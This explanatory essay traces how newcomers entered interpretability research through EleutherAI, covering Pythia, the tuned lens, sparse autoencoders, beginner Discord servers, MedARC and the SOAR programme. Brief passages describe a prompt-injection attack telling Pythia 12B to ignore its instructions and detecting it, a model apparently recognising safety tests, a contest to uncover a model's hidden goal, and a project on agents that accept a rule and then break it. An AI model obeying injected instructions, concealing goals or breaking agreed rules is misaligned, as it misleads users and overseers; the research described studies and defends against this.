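In EleutherAI's retrospective, she writes that she "fell backwards" into the best opportunity she would ever get by being in the right place at the right time. She says people were willing to share knowledge as long as she was willing to learn, and that she learned a ton. There was certainly some luck in it, but her résumé suggests it was less accidental than that. Someone planning a large project had already had a chance to see her do careful, tedious work elsewhere. She got in partly through a personal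 connection, much as a student might get into a lab on a professor's recommendation, and an equally able person who had never been admitted to BigScience would not have had that advantage.

Schoelkopf also had a much bigger job than Khan's. A mistake in her work could have wasted weeks of computing, whereas Khan would only have had to rerun his test. She later helped lead maintenance of EleutherAI's evaluation software, though she is no longer on the staff list.

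### Reading a prediction before it is finished

The tuned lens began with a blog post. A transformer builds up its prediction of the next token in layers. At each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. If hₗ is the hidden state going into layer l and Fₗ is what the layer contributes, then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, W, to give every token in its vocabulary a score. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist tried doing this final step early, on the hidden states of the middle layers:

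LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W

In GPT-2, this "logit lens" showed guesses that mostly got closer to the final answer from layer to layer. It needed no training, and anyone with the model's weights could use it.

The logit lens also failed on many models. In 2021 nostalgebraist reported that it revealed little about the GPT-Neo models, and that a version that kept the model's last layer only partly worked. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BigScience's BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

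Early layers may hold the right information in a form that W can't decode. Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers, and the final step treats the first as evidence for "cat" and the second as evidence for "dog". If layer 5 stores them in the opposite order, the logit lens will give "cat" whenever the evidence favours "dog". Later layers may also add roughly the same amount to the hidden state for any text, and the logit lens leaves that out.

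The tuned lens corrects for both by learning an adjustment for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(h) = LogitLens(Aₗh + bₗ)

Aₗ is a square matrix, which can swap, stretch or mix the numbers in the hidden state, and bₗ is a fixed list of numbers to add. This kind of adjustment is an affine map. In the invented model, training would make Aₗ swap the two entries.

To find A and b, the team left the model itself unchanged and adjusted the map until the lens's prediction q was as close as possible to the model's final prediction p, averaged over a large sample of text. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

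D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the model ends up giving "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "London" 0.2, and the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. It is zero when the two agree.

The team trained the lens to match the model's own final output. If they had trained it to predict the actual next word, the lens might have learned things about English that the model hadn't, making it look as if the model had learned them too. Training on the model's output doesn't reward the lens for learning these extra things.

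The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens across the models tested, the largest of which was GPT-NeoX-20B, and was less skewed towards particular tokens. In most layers of a GPT-Neo model, the logit lens's average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own. On the same measure, Pythia 160M and the largest Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. Training a full set of maps for the tuned lens took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

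A lens can make good predictions without relying on the same information as the model. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that affected the lens most, erased each one inside the model by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens more usually affected the model more too, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

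They also tried the lens on prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input to take control of it. Their attack told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. A detector that had been shown only the layer-by-layer predictions for normal prompts picked out the attacks perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. They compared this with a simpler method, which checks whether a middle layer's hidden state is unusual, and openly report that the tuned lens clearly beat it on only one task and lost on two.

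A last experiment required Pythia's checkpoints. For each question in 11 sets, the team recorded how far into training the model's answer stopped changing, and after how many layers it stopped changing in the finished model. In all 11 sets, questions that took longer to learn also tended to take more layers. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens in eight of the sets.

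### Nora Belrose picks it up

Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman developed the idea for the tuned lens early in 2022. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project sat unfinished until Nora Belrose took it over. The group had asked her to finish the original idea, but she added several projects of her own, including work on detecting something like deception inside a model. The paper appeared in March 2023 with Belrose as first author and Ostrovsky as second. It credits nostalgebraist with the logit lens and thanks them for discussions, but they are not among its eight authors.

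A friend told Belrose about the server and the research going on in its Pythia channel. She was new to EleutherAI but not to research. *Nora Belrose*, a page on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR AI, lists two earlier publications. One, from September 2022, describes a software package for systems that learn by imitating examples or from people's preferences. The other, from January 2023, shows how to beat a superhuman Go program by tricking it into blunders. The tuned lens paper gives FAR AI as her second affiliation. She may have been fairly new to interpretability, but her earlier research was the most useful part of her preparation for finishing an abandoned project. She now heads interpretability research at EleutherAI.

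She has written that she "definitely couldn't have done" much of her work without EleutherAI's computing power and volunteers. CoreWeave provided the computers for the tuned lens. Her co-authors included Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley and Danny Halawi, who had recently used the logit lens to study how models respond to misleading examples. The team repeated that study on models where the logit lens didn't work.

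### What they didn't have to choose

Khan, Schoelkopf and Belrose all joined projects that someone else had already decided were worth doing. Biderman had settled on the question behind Pythia and what the suite would have to control for. The issue Khan answered described a gap in an existing set of models, and he could tell whether his test ran. Belrose had the most to work from, because someone had written up the original method and then where it failed, and two more people had sketched a repair. Any replacement had to work on GPT-Neo, which she could check in an afternoon.

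This is a sensible way to start, and doctoral students often begin with an advisor's problem too. Belrose, who had published the most research of the three, went further than the others by adding her own questions. With only three people, this may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a server's members can more easily give a capable person a good first task than teach them to find a second.

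Their accounts also leave out how they learned. All three are grateful for the people or resources they found, but none describes a mistake that somebody caught or a plan that somebody talked them out of. The channels may well contain many examples of both.

### Newer models and newer lenses

EleutherAI still presents Pythia as part of its open infrastructure. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, on the Pythia models. The models are small and weak by 2026 standards, and they have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They are still useful for studying how a model learns from text, but much less useful for studying how an AI agent behaves.

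Researchers now have better tools than Pythia for some questions. With Pythia, they could only see which passages a model happened to memorise. Hubble, a suite of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters released in October 2025, was trained on data that included deliberately planted texts, such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions, so researchers can compare what a model memorised with a known list. The bibliography *Mohammad Aflah Khan* includes the Hubble paper, so Khan has helped build a successor to the models he started with.

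He is also second author of *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues about what the whole field should study. They object that developers usually patch a finished model's bad behaviour without asking why training produced it. They want researchers to predict such behaviour, then learn to step in during training, and eventually design training that avoids it. The pronoun experiment is one of their examples. They think memorisation research has made good progress, but that fairness research is behind and "seems largely uninterested in catching up". The experiment therefore doesn't seem to have started the line of work its authors hoped for. The paper gives Khan's affiliation as the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, so EleutherAI doesn't deserve all the credit for how his judgement developed.

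The tuned lens has a newer rival. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which also uses one matrix per layer to correct the logit lens but gets it in another way. Instead of fitting the matrix to the model's final prediction, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in a layer's hidden state would alter the final hidden states at that position and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

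Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect appears. The tuned lens estimates what the model would predict next if it stopped at a given layer. The Jacobian lens identifies words the model is disposed to use now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens found "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to have recognised a safety test, which is useful to people running such tests. Someone who only wants to know at which layer a prediction settles can still use the tuned lens.

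*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the paper's main claims held up on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and calls the new lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the new lens did badly on GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens had originally worked. The first result looked like a success, but the lens was mostly predicting commas and spaces, which the scoring method happened to reward. Even with the best settings, it was roughly a hundred times worse than the logit lens at ranking the target words.

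## The sparse autoencoder paper and its mixed team

The tuned lens shows which token a model would predict partway through its calculation, but not what in the text it is responding to. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to identify this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by training a small second network to split a model's hidden state into parts that each have one meaning.

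Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs all listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Cunningham also listed MATS, a selective mentoring programme, and Ewart also listed the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Lee Sharkey was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Robert Huben listed no affiliation. The team posted its progress online all summer, so outsiders can see some of the corrections that are missing from Khan's, Schoelkopf's and Belrose's accounts.

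### More features than neurons

A neuron is one position in a layer's list of numbers. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic suggested a cause, which they called superposition. A model may represent more features (an apostrophe, a legal term, a passage in German) than it has neurons by giving each one a direction that can run across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this does little harm when few features are active at once.

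Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model uses three features. An apostrophe adds only to the first neuron, in the direction (1, 0), and a legal term only to the second, in the direction (0, 1). The number five adds to both, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so both neurons are polysemantic. If their activations are (3, 4), the cause could be a "five" of strength 5 (5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4), or an apostrophe of strength 3 together with a legal term of strength 4.

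A sparse autoencoder favours the explanation with fewer parts. It computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

where x is the layer's list of numbers and each row of M is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder measures how far x points along each direction, adds an adjustment b, and sets any negative result to zero (the ReLU step). This leaves a list of feature strengths, c. It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to get a copy of the original, x̂. In the example, x scores 3, 4 and 5 along the three directions, and adjustments of −3, −4 and 0 leave only the "five" switched on.

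Training changes M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and α sets its weight. Both explanations of (3, 4) reproduce it exactly, so neither has any reconstruction loss. But with α at 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the "five" and 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the apostrophe and legal term. The team also kept every direction at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could have avoided the penalty by lengthening the directions and lowering the strengths to match.

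### From Conjecture to a Discord thread

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had proposed the method in December 2022 at Leahy's company, Conjecture. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they made artificial data out of features they already knew, and were slightly surprised that such a simple autoencoder could recover them. On a small language model, the results were unclear. They worried that the method might take more computation than training the model had, and discussed whether to continue. By April 2023, when Sharkey posted *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the group had found little time for the work.

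Cunningham and Riggs picked it up, but Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they needed their own. Riggs wrote the original notebook, according to the project's README, and Sharkey answered questions. In their first *Replication* post, in June, Cunningham and Riggs (2023) released code that repeated the experiments on artificial data. MATS had not yet started, and they planned to continue in the weeks before it did. Two weeks later, in a second *Replication* post, they extended the work to a small transformer. They invited readers to the project's thread on EleutherAI's server and asked the public for a few thousand dollars to pay for the next experiment.

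They had also found a mistake in the original. Sharkey had divided the sparsity penalty by the dictionary size, the number of features in the autoencoder. For the same feature strengths, the penalty was therefore only a quarter as large with 2,048 features as with 512, unless somebody raised α to compensate. This division produced a diagonal band of good settings on Conjecture's charts, which had led its researchers to conclude that they must search for α and the dictionary size together. Once the newcomers removed the division, one value of α worked across a wide range of sizes.

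Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly of me". He thought he remembered Logan Smith (another name Riggs publishes under) spotting it, but Cunningham's post illustrates the point with a diagram by Huben. Either way, less experienced people corrected the more experienced one. Sharkey himself pointed out another flaw, that the penalty makes feature strengths come out too low. A commenter checked this with a single feature whose true strength is 2. If α is 1, the loss is (2 − c)² + c, which is smallest when the estimated strength c is 1.5.

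For *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), Riggs studied a feature in Pythia 70M that seemed to detect the dollar signs that mark mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The strongest examples all fitted, but strong examples can mislead, so Riggs also looked at weak ones and found the dollar sign of a "$100 billion tariff" near the bottom of the range. Adding "sold" to a test phrase made the feature's activity fall sharply, while adding mathematical words raised it. Riggs thanks Neel Nanda for pushing for a more exact understanding of this feature, and the researcher Wes Gurnee for picking it out.

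Sharkey has described the paper as a project he supervised. He supplied the idea, answered questions and commented on drafts. The posts don't show how often he met the others, whether he talked them out of anything, how Cunningham and Riggs met, or when Ewart joined. In his posts, Cunningham thanks Sharkey but doesn't say whether Sharkey was his assigned mentor at MATS. MATS's page on the paper lists only Cunningham as a fellow.

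When they announced the paper, the team gave some indication of who had done what by directing questions about interpretability scores to Cunningham, about the test on a particular task to Ewart, and about individual features to Riggs. Huben had commented on drafts and written a plain-language guide to the original idea, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023). In the comments on his later post *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), he said he had not worked on the training side of the project. Yet he is the first author of the version in the proceedings of a 2024 conference (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). The listing includes no reason for the new order.

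The team also had help from unusually good peers. Belrose and members of OpenAI's interpretability team discussed the experiments with the team, and Biderman and Leo Gao read drafts. CoreWeave provided computers through EleutherAI, OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and grants supported Riggs and Huben.

### Testing the features

The team mostly studied Pythia 70M and 410M, whose hidden states have 512 and 1,024 numbers, using text from the Pile. Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one GPU.

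To score a feature, the team showed GPT-4 five passages that activated it strongly and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to guess the feature's activity on each token of ten more passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the guessed and actual activity, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the guesses were useless. The first five features in one layer scored 0.57 (the number five, plus some names and nouns), 0.55 (the letter W and words starting with it), 0.33 (parts of names), 0.19 (legal terms) and −0.11 (actions).

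These scores are modest, so they are best judged against those of other methods. The team also tested individual positions in the hidden state, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values look least like a bell curve. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than any of these. By layer 4 of Pythia 70M they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

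An early version of this test had looked like a failure. In July, Cunningham (2023) reported in *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* that features from the hidden state scored no better than its individual positions when strong and random passages were combined. This combined score was misleading because some positions stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, so the description "numeric values" separates that passage from a random one without predicting any differences within it. When Cunningham scored strong and random passages separately, the features scored higher on both. Researchers can easily fool themselves by changing the measure after a bad result, but Cunningham had a specific reason to change it, and in the September paper the features also did better on the combined score in most layers.

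A good description doesn't show that the model uses the feature. To test this, the team used a task called indirect object identification. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to somebody, and should answer "Bob". The team ran the model on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the feature strengths. Then they returned to the original sentence and replaced the hidden state x in one layer with

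x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, cⱼ is its strength in the Bob sentence and c̄ⱼ is its strength in the Vanessa sentence. The sum covers only the features they chose to swap. If the model relies on those features, a few swaps should move its prediction towards Vanessa.

In layer 11 of Pythia 410M, the team needed fewer swaps and smaller changes with sparse features than with PCA to get equally close to the Vanessa prediction. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which is good evidence that the advantage came from sparsity. They didn't try ICA on this task, although it had been the strongest alternative in the scoring test. The features also left out a good deal of the information the model uses. When the team replaced the hidden state in one layer of Pythia 70M with the autoencoder's copy, perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

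### What readers caught

The team announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One reader asked whether they had tried ICA, then noticed that it was in the paper. An author replied anyway and volunteered that the team had given ICA 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders, because they hadn't found a working version for GPUs and had used a slower one. The gap was probably smaller for the hidden state. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report using about 4 million examples for ICA there and 5 to 50 million for the autoencoders.

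The author doubted that more data would help much, because ICA can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions, which leaves no room for rare features. But the author conceded that a fully trained ICA might beat the one in the paper, and encouraged the reader to give the job to a student. Nobody in the thread reported a result. The autoencoder's lead in the early layers was large and might well have held against a fully trained ICA. In layer 4, ICA had already matched the autoencoder on less data, so the comparison there remains open.

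Another reader, Scott, pointed out that the paper had no related-work section and that its introduction cited mostly other safety teams, and listed several academic papers on sparse networks. The author admitted to a big gap in their knowledge and promised to add more background. The current version has a related-work section that cites three of the papers Scott listed, and it thanks Scott Emmons, presumably the same person, for feedback.

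A comment is enough to fix a bibliography, but a missing experiment can take someone days to run. A supervisor can insist that it be run before publication. Sharkey either didn't ask for a better ICA test or didn't think it was worth the delay.

### Rapid adoption

Anthropic published a very similar method within weeks. In a comparison of the two projects, Huben traced both to the Conjecture report, though he wasn't sure how directly Anthropic had drawn on it. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, compared with his team's 10 million, and found a way to revive features that never became active. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report in 2022 and replicated it by June 2023, so the method would almost certainly have spread without the Discord team. Sharkey guessed that even his original report had sped up this line of research by only 0.1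 to 4 months.

Nanda soon replicated Anthropic's work and wrote in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) that he was excited about the method's potential. By May 2024 Cunningham was at Anthropic and had co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model. At OpenAI, EleutherAI co-founder Leo Gao led the work in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which controlled sparsity directly by keeping only the k strongest features, an approach known as TopK.

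Huben was less impressed than many outsiders. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he estimated by eye that a feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge matched its name in fewer than 10% of its activations. He worried more that researchers couldn't choose a feature in advance and rely on the method to find it.

### Same data, different features

Conjecture had argued that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right", so a feature found by two autoencoders was probably real. Riggs repeated this reasoning in July 2023, but the team already had reasons to doubt it. In one of their June experiments, most features in a dictionary of 2,048 had no counterpart in one of 4,096, though many of the unmatched features were never active. Riggs later added a note that one dictionary contained apparently meaningful features missing from another.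 The September paper mentions, in an appendix, some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up a model's activity.

They left it to others to measure the problem. Two EleutherAI researchers, Paulo and Belrose (2025), did so in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired up the 32,768 features in each and counted a pair as shared if the two features pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

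Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these made sense, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, and that nobody should treat it as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

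The 2023 team had used autoencoders with the older penalty, which do better on this test. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with that penalty than with TopK, and more with small dictionaries than large ones. Earlier researchers had reported over 90% overlap for small autoencoders on GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues had hoped that researchers would one day list all of a model's features and so rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception, but that would take very large dictionaries, which overlap least.

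The interpretability scores are also weaker evidence than they seemed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality were broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score can't by itself show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. The 2023 team had compared its features with random directions inside a trained model, but had not tried a random model. This objection applies less to the Vanessa test because a random model can't do the task.

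More recent work makes the seed problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. They used a different model and matching rule, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%. Removing the features that rarely reappeared made little difference to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many of them. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of these unstable features, compared with 11% of the stable ones. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the hidden state, even though the individual features pointed in different directions.

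By July 2025 Nanda, too, had become less enthusiastic about the method, describing it in an interview with Robert Wiblin as useful but overhyped. His team at Google DeepMind had found that researchers who already know which concept they want, such as a harmful request, do better with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state and needs much less computing. The team's autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models had needed 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3. But teams with sparse autoencoders had won a contest at Anthropic to discover a model's hidden goal, a task where researchers don't know what they are looking for and a probe is much less help.

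### Good judgement or good timing?

These disappointments came later, so they don't show whether the team had good taste. By June 2023, the method had worked on artificial data but struggled on a real model, and its inventors doubted they could afford to scale it up. Still, trying it took few resources, and Sharkey was willing to answer questions. The newcomers could also check their early results against published ones, so they would have learned within weeks if the idea was hopeless. According to Nanda, researchers usually wait far longer to find that out.

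Sharkey and his colleagues had already picked the problem, building on Anthropic's work. The newcomers decided to copy the method before changing it, and to test it against several alternatives instead of presenting only the best features. Those were good decisions, and Sharkey may have influenced them. They were also lucky in their timing. A year earlier they would have had neither Pythia to study nor GPT-4 to describe what they found, and six months later Anthropic would already have published.

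## Beginner servers and EleutherAI's summer programme

In early 2023, Víctor Levoso Fernández set up a Discord server on mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a model's internals to work out the algorithm it has learned. The server was for the many people who want to do interpretability research but, unlike Cunningham and Riggs, have no published method to copy and no inventor to answer their questions.

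AI Safety Camp, an online programme that puts volunteers into research teams, had just turned away many people who wanted to do this kind of work. One project, on how transformers search for solutions, was the first choice of 46 applicants. From March to June 2023, the team trained transformers to solve two-dimensional mazes, and it also published a blog post, according to *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, a page by one of the participants. Levoso thought people with basic computer science skills could do many more projects like this and learn the rest along the way, but that they lacked projects to join and people to lead them.

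Neel Nanda had already published a list of 200 open problems in the field. When he mentioned it under Levoso's announcement, Levoso replied that the server already linked to it. Levoso wanted a way to get people to work on the problems. Beginners can use a list like Nanda's to find questions that an experienced researcher finds interesting, but they can't learn from it that their first result is boring or that they should stop.

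A reader asked Levoso why he didn't use EleutherAI's server, which had busy interpretability channels and more than 22,000 members. He answered that small projects of this kind weren't happening there and that it wasn't a place for beginners' questions. Another member of the new server thought that EleutherAI's was good for keeping up with AI safety but that small projects needed a smaller, more dedicated community. Levoso said he would consider the new server a success if it led to a few projects that wouldn't have happened otherwise, even if it later became inactive.

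### What the project server produced

Levoso led the first project himself. His plan, *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability* (Levoso Fernández, 2023), was to study a DeepMind method in which researchers trained a transformer on records of many attempts at many tasks. The researchers claimed that the model could then learn a new task by trial and error without any change to its weights. Sceptics suspected that it just imitated an incompetent learner when it didn't know what to do. Levoso wanted to train a small version and examine its internals to see who was right.

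Levoso hoped for three to five people, working about ten hours a week for three or four months. The plan is clear about the engineering. The team would train the model on toy tasks, adapt Nanda's software for inspecting transformers, and build an interactive tool for running experiments. After that, they would look for techniques in the literature and try things. Levoso sensibly left this part open, since the early results would decide which experiments were worth running. But Nanda says newcomers tend to get stuck at this exploration stage, and the person guiding the team had only recently trained in interpretability himself.

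By late 2023 Levoso had trained a model, but in *Out-of-context learning interpretability* (Levoso Fernández, 2023) he demoted the project to a backup plan because he expected mostly "boring" results. He had also noticed that several people can't easily share the work of setting up code and training one model, so half a team might have nothing to do for the first few weeks. The Pile's volunteers had avoided this problem by dividing up its sources. Levoso wrote the new proposal for AI Safety Camp, and he had set up the server to help applicants rejected by that programme.

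The best research he worked on came out the following year. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer finds a path through a branching tree. Levoso, listed as an independent researcher, was one of three equal lead authors, as was Abhay Sheshadri, who had helped him come up with the camp proposal.

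The model receives a shuffled list of the connections in a tree of 16 nodes, then a goal and a starting point, and has to write out the path between them. It has six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

Suppose node 1 leads to nodes 2 and 5, node 2 leads to 3, and node 3 leads to 4, the goal. At node 1, the model chooses between 2 and 5 by working backwards from the goal. The first layer labels each node with the node that leads to it. The second layer looks up 4 and finds 3, the third looks up 3 and finds 2, and the fourth looks up 2 and finds 1. This path reaches node 1 through node 2, so the model picks 2. With six layers, it can work back five levels this way.

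To test the explanation, the team replaced a layer's attention output for one tree with its output for another. They chose trees for which the explanation predicts the same output. For the third layer, this meant two trees with the same node two levels above the goal. On paths of up to five steps, the model did almost as well after the swap as before. On longer paths, the last two layers behaved differently. The model also traced partial paths from other nodes and joined them, and when this wasn't enough, it used a rule of thumb about which nodes were dead ends.

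This is careful work on much the same subject that the 46 applicants had wanted to study. The server's founder was involved, but it isn't otherwise clear how much the server had to do with it.

The server's reading group is better documented. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading group*, an invitation from September 2023, the group had met for 22 weeks. Members voted each week on a shortlist of four or five papers, and sometimes an author came to answer questions. These visits may teach some research taste, since an author can explain which experiments failed before the published ones worked. The group claims on its website that many members have formed "fruitful partnerships" through it, but names none of them. At *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026), a weekend event that was probably on the same server, the organisers ranked projects using a website's ordinary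 voting system, so entrants found out whether people liked their work, but not necessarily what was wrong with it.

About three years after founding the server, Levoso asked for money to run it properly. In the request, *mechanistic interpretability discord events and research*, Victor and Burny wrote that the server had more than 3,000 members but had "never been very active for the number of people lurking on it". They asked for anything from $500, mostly for computing, to $180,000, which would pay them both to work on it full time for a year. They warned that people might not want to use the server, or that it might become active without producing good research. The funding page showed no bids.

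Levoso was probably right in 2023 that beginners needed people to lead projects. The server attracted thousands of people who might have joined projects, but that didn't provide people to lead them, and he was doing most of that work in his spare time.

### MedARC's rules for volunteers

Paul Scotti had similar problems outside AI safety and responded with stricter rules. He helps run MedARC, a medical AI community that does research on a public Discord server. In *How to structure open science collaborations online* (Scotti, 2025), he describes how such projects go wrong. Newcomers can't tell from the chat how far a project has got. Leads spend time explaining the project to people who then disappear, or teaching keen beginners while the research stalls. Volunteers don't have to finish anything, and a team without a definite goal can drift in several directions and never produce a paper.

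Scotti wants each project to have a lead who would be doing the research anyway, such as a doctoral student writing a thesis on it. He also wants the lead to do more of the work than anyone else. The lead keeps the most important tasks or gives them to people who have proved reliable. New volunteers get work that won't hold up the project if they vanish. Scotti doesn't mind two people doing the same job, since one of them may not finish.

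A newcomer starts by silently watching the next group video call and reading the code's documentation, the channel history and the meeting notes. The newcomer then does a small task, which Scotti calls a "gatekeeping" task, such as copying the code and reproducing one analysis. He advises leads not to give newcomers private tutorials or access to the shared computers until they have done this much. Newcomers should ask questions in the public channel, where somebody other than the lead may answer and others can learn from the reply.

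He is more generous about credit. Anyone whose code helped the project becomes an author, even if the final paper leaves out the idea they were exploring, but coming to a few meetings is not enough. The paper states who did what.

Scotti credits this approach with two papers on MindEye, a system that uses brain scans to reconstruct the pictures a person was looking at. They appeared at two of the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS in 2023 and ICML in 2024. The later version of MindEye needed only an hour of scans from a new person. The papers have 12 and 11 authors, but only Scotti and two others are on both, which is about what you would expect when a few people stay and the volunteers come and go.

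Two successful projects under one lead don't show that the rules caused the success, and Scotti doesn't compare these projects with ones run differently. He has better evidence that sharing computers helps. Stability AI gave the MindEye volunteers plenty of computing power at first, and when it paused this support, they went back to their own machines and the collaboration slowed dramatically.

Scotti designed the rules to get papers finished, and some of them make it harder to learn. He tells leads, "You should not be mentoring people through every step", which saves the lead's time but leaves struggling beginners to other volunteers. The reproduction task gives newcomers a result they can check, and in the group calls they can watch the lead abandon ideas that aren't working, which people working alone rarely see. But Scotti wants leads to judge each idea by whether it helps make a publishable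 finding or a compelling story, and this could easily teach beginners to drop results that are true but inconvenient.

### Five weeks with a mentor

EleutherAI decided to provide mentors, and in July 2025 it invited entry-level researchers to apply for its *Summer of Open Science*, a programme that August. The idea had come from a conversation in the server's off-topic channel. In a retrospective the following May, EleutherAI explained that many newcomers wanted to contribute, often without research experience, and that members had noticed there was no onboarding for them.

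The programme became SOAR, and EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) describes its second edition. It ran entirely online for five weeks, and participants met on the group's Discord server. Anyone could apply, with or without research experience, and the organisers chose people by how much they could contribute to a project. Participants joined a project that a mentor had already planned, and got credit for their work if it led to a publication.

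The 2026 list has 16 projects, a good number of them on astronomy, with others on drones and singing synthesisers. These are some of the ones on interpretability and safety:

| Project | People | Hours a week | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether autoencoder features depend on the random seed | 1–2 | 15 or more | Blog post |
| Right answers reached for the wrong reasons | 3–10 | 6 | Test set, code, report or blog post |
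| Whether autoencoders find real hierarchies of features | 3–6 | 10–20 | Testing tools, blog post or paper |
| Predicting which inoculation prompts work | 1–4 | 20–25 | Technical write-up, possibly a paper |
| Agents that agree to a rule and then break it | 2–6 | 10–20 | Test tools, data, results for a paper |

A participant who works six hours a week puts in 30 hours altogether, but some of the astronomy projects ask for up to 30 hours a week, or 150 in total. The mentors asked for between 26 and 71 people across the 16 projects, which is at most four or five per project on average. In 2025, the organisers accepted 142 people for 12 projects, or about 12 per project. EleutherAI says it made "rookie mistakes" the first time and has taken steps to fix them. It doesn't say what they were, but the smaller teams should give each beginner more of the mentor's attention.

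Many mentors also set preparatory work. For the project on right answers and wrong reasons, participants were asked to run a model on five simple reasoning problems and write three of their own before the start. Each of their own problems needed a plain version, one with a subtle hint and one with a misleading hint. The team would then compare the model's answers, written reasoning and internal activity across the three versions. The preparation could introduce participants to one difficulty of designing the experiment, which is writing a misleading hint that doesn't also make the problem harder.

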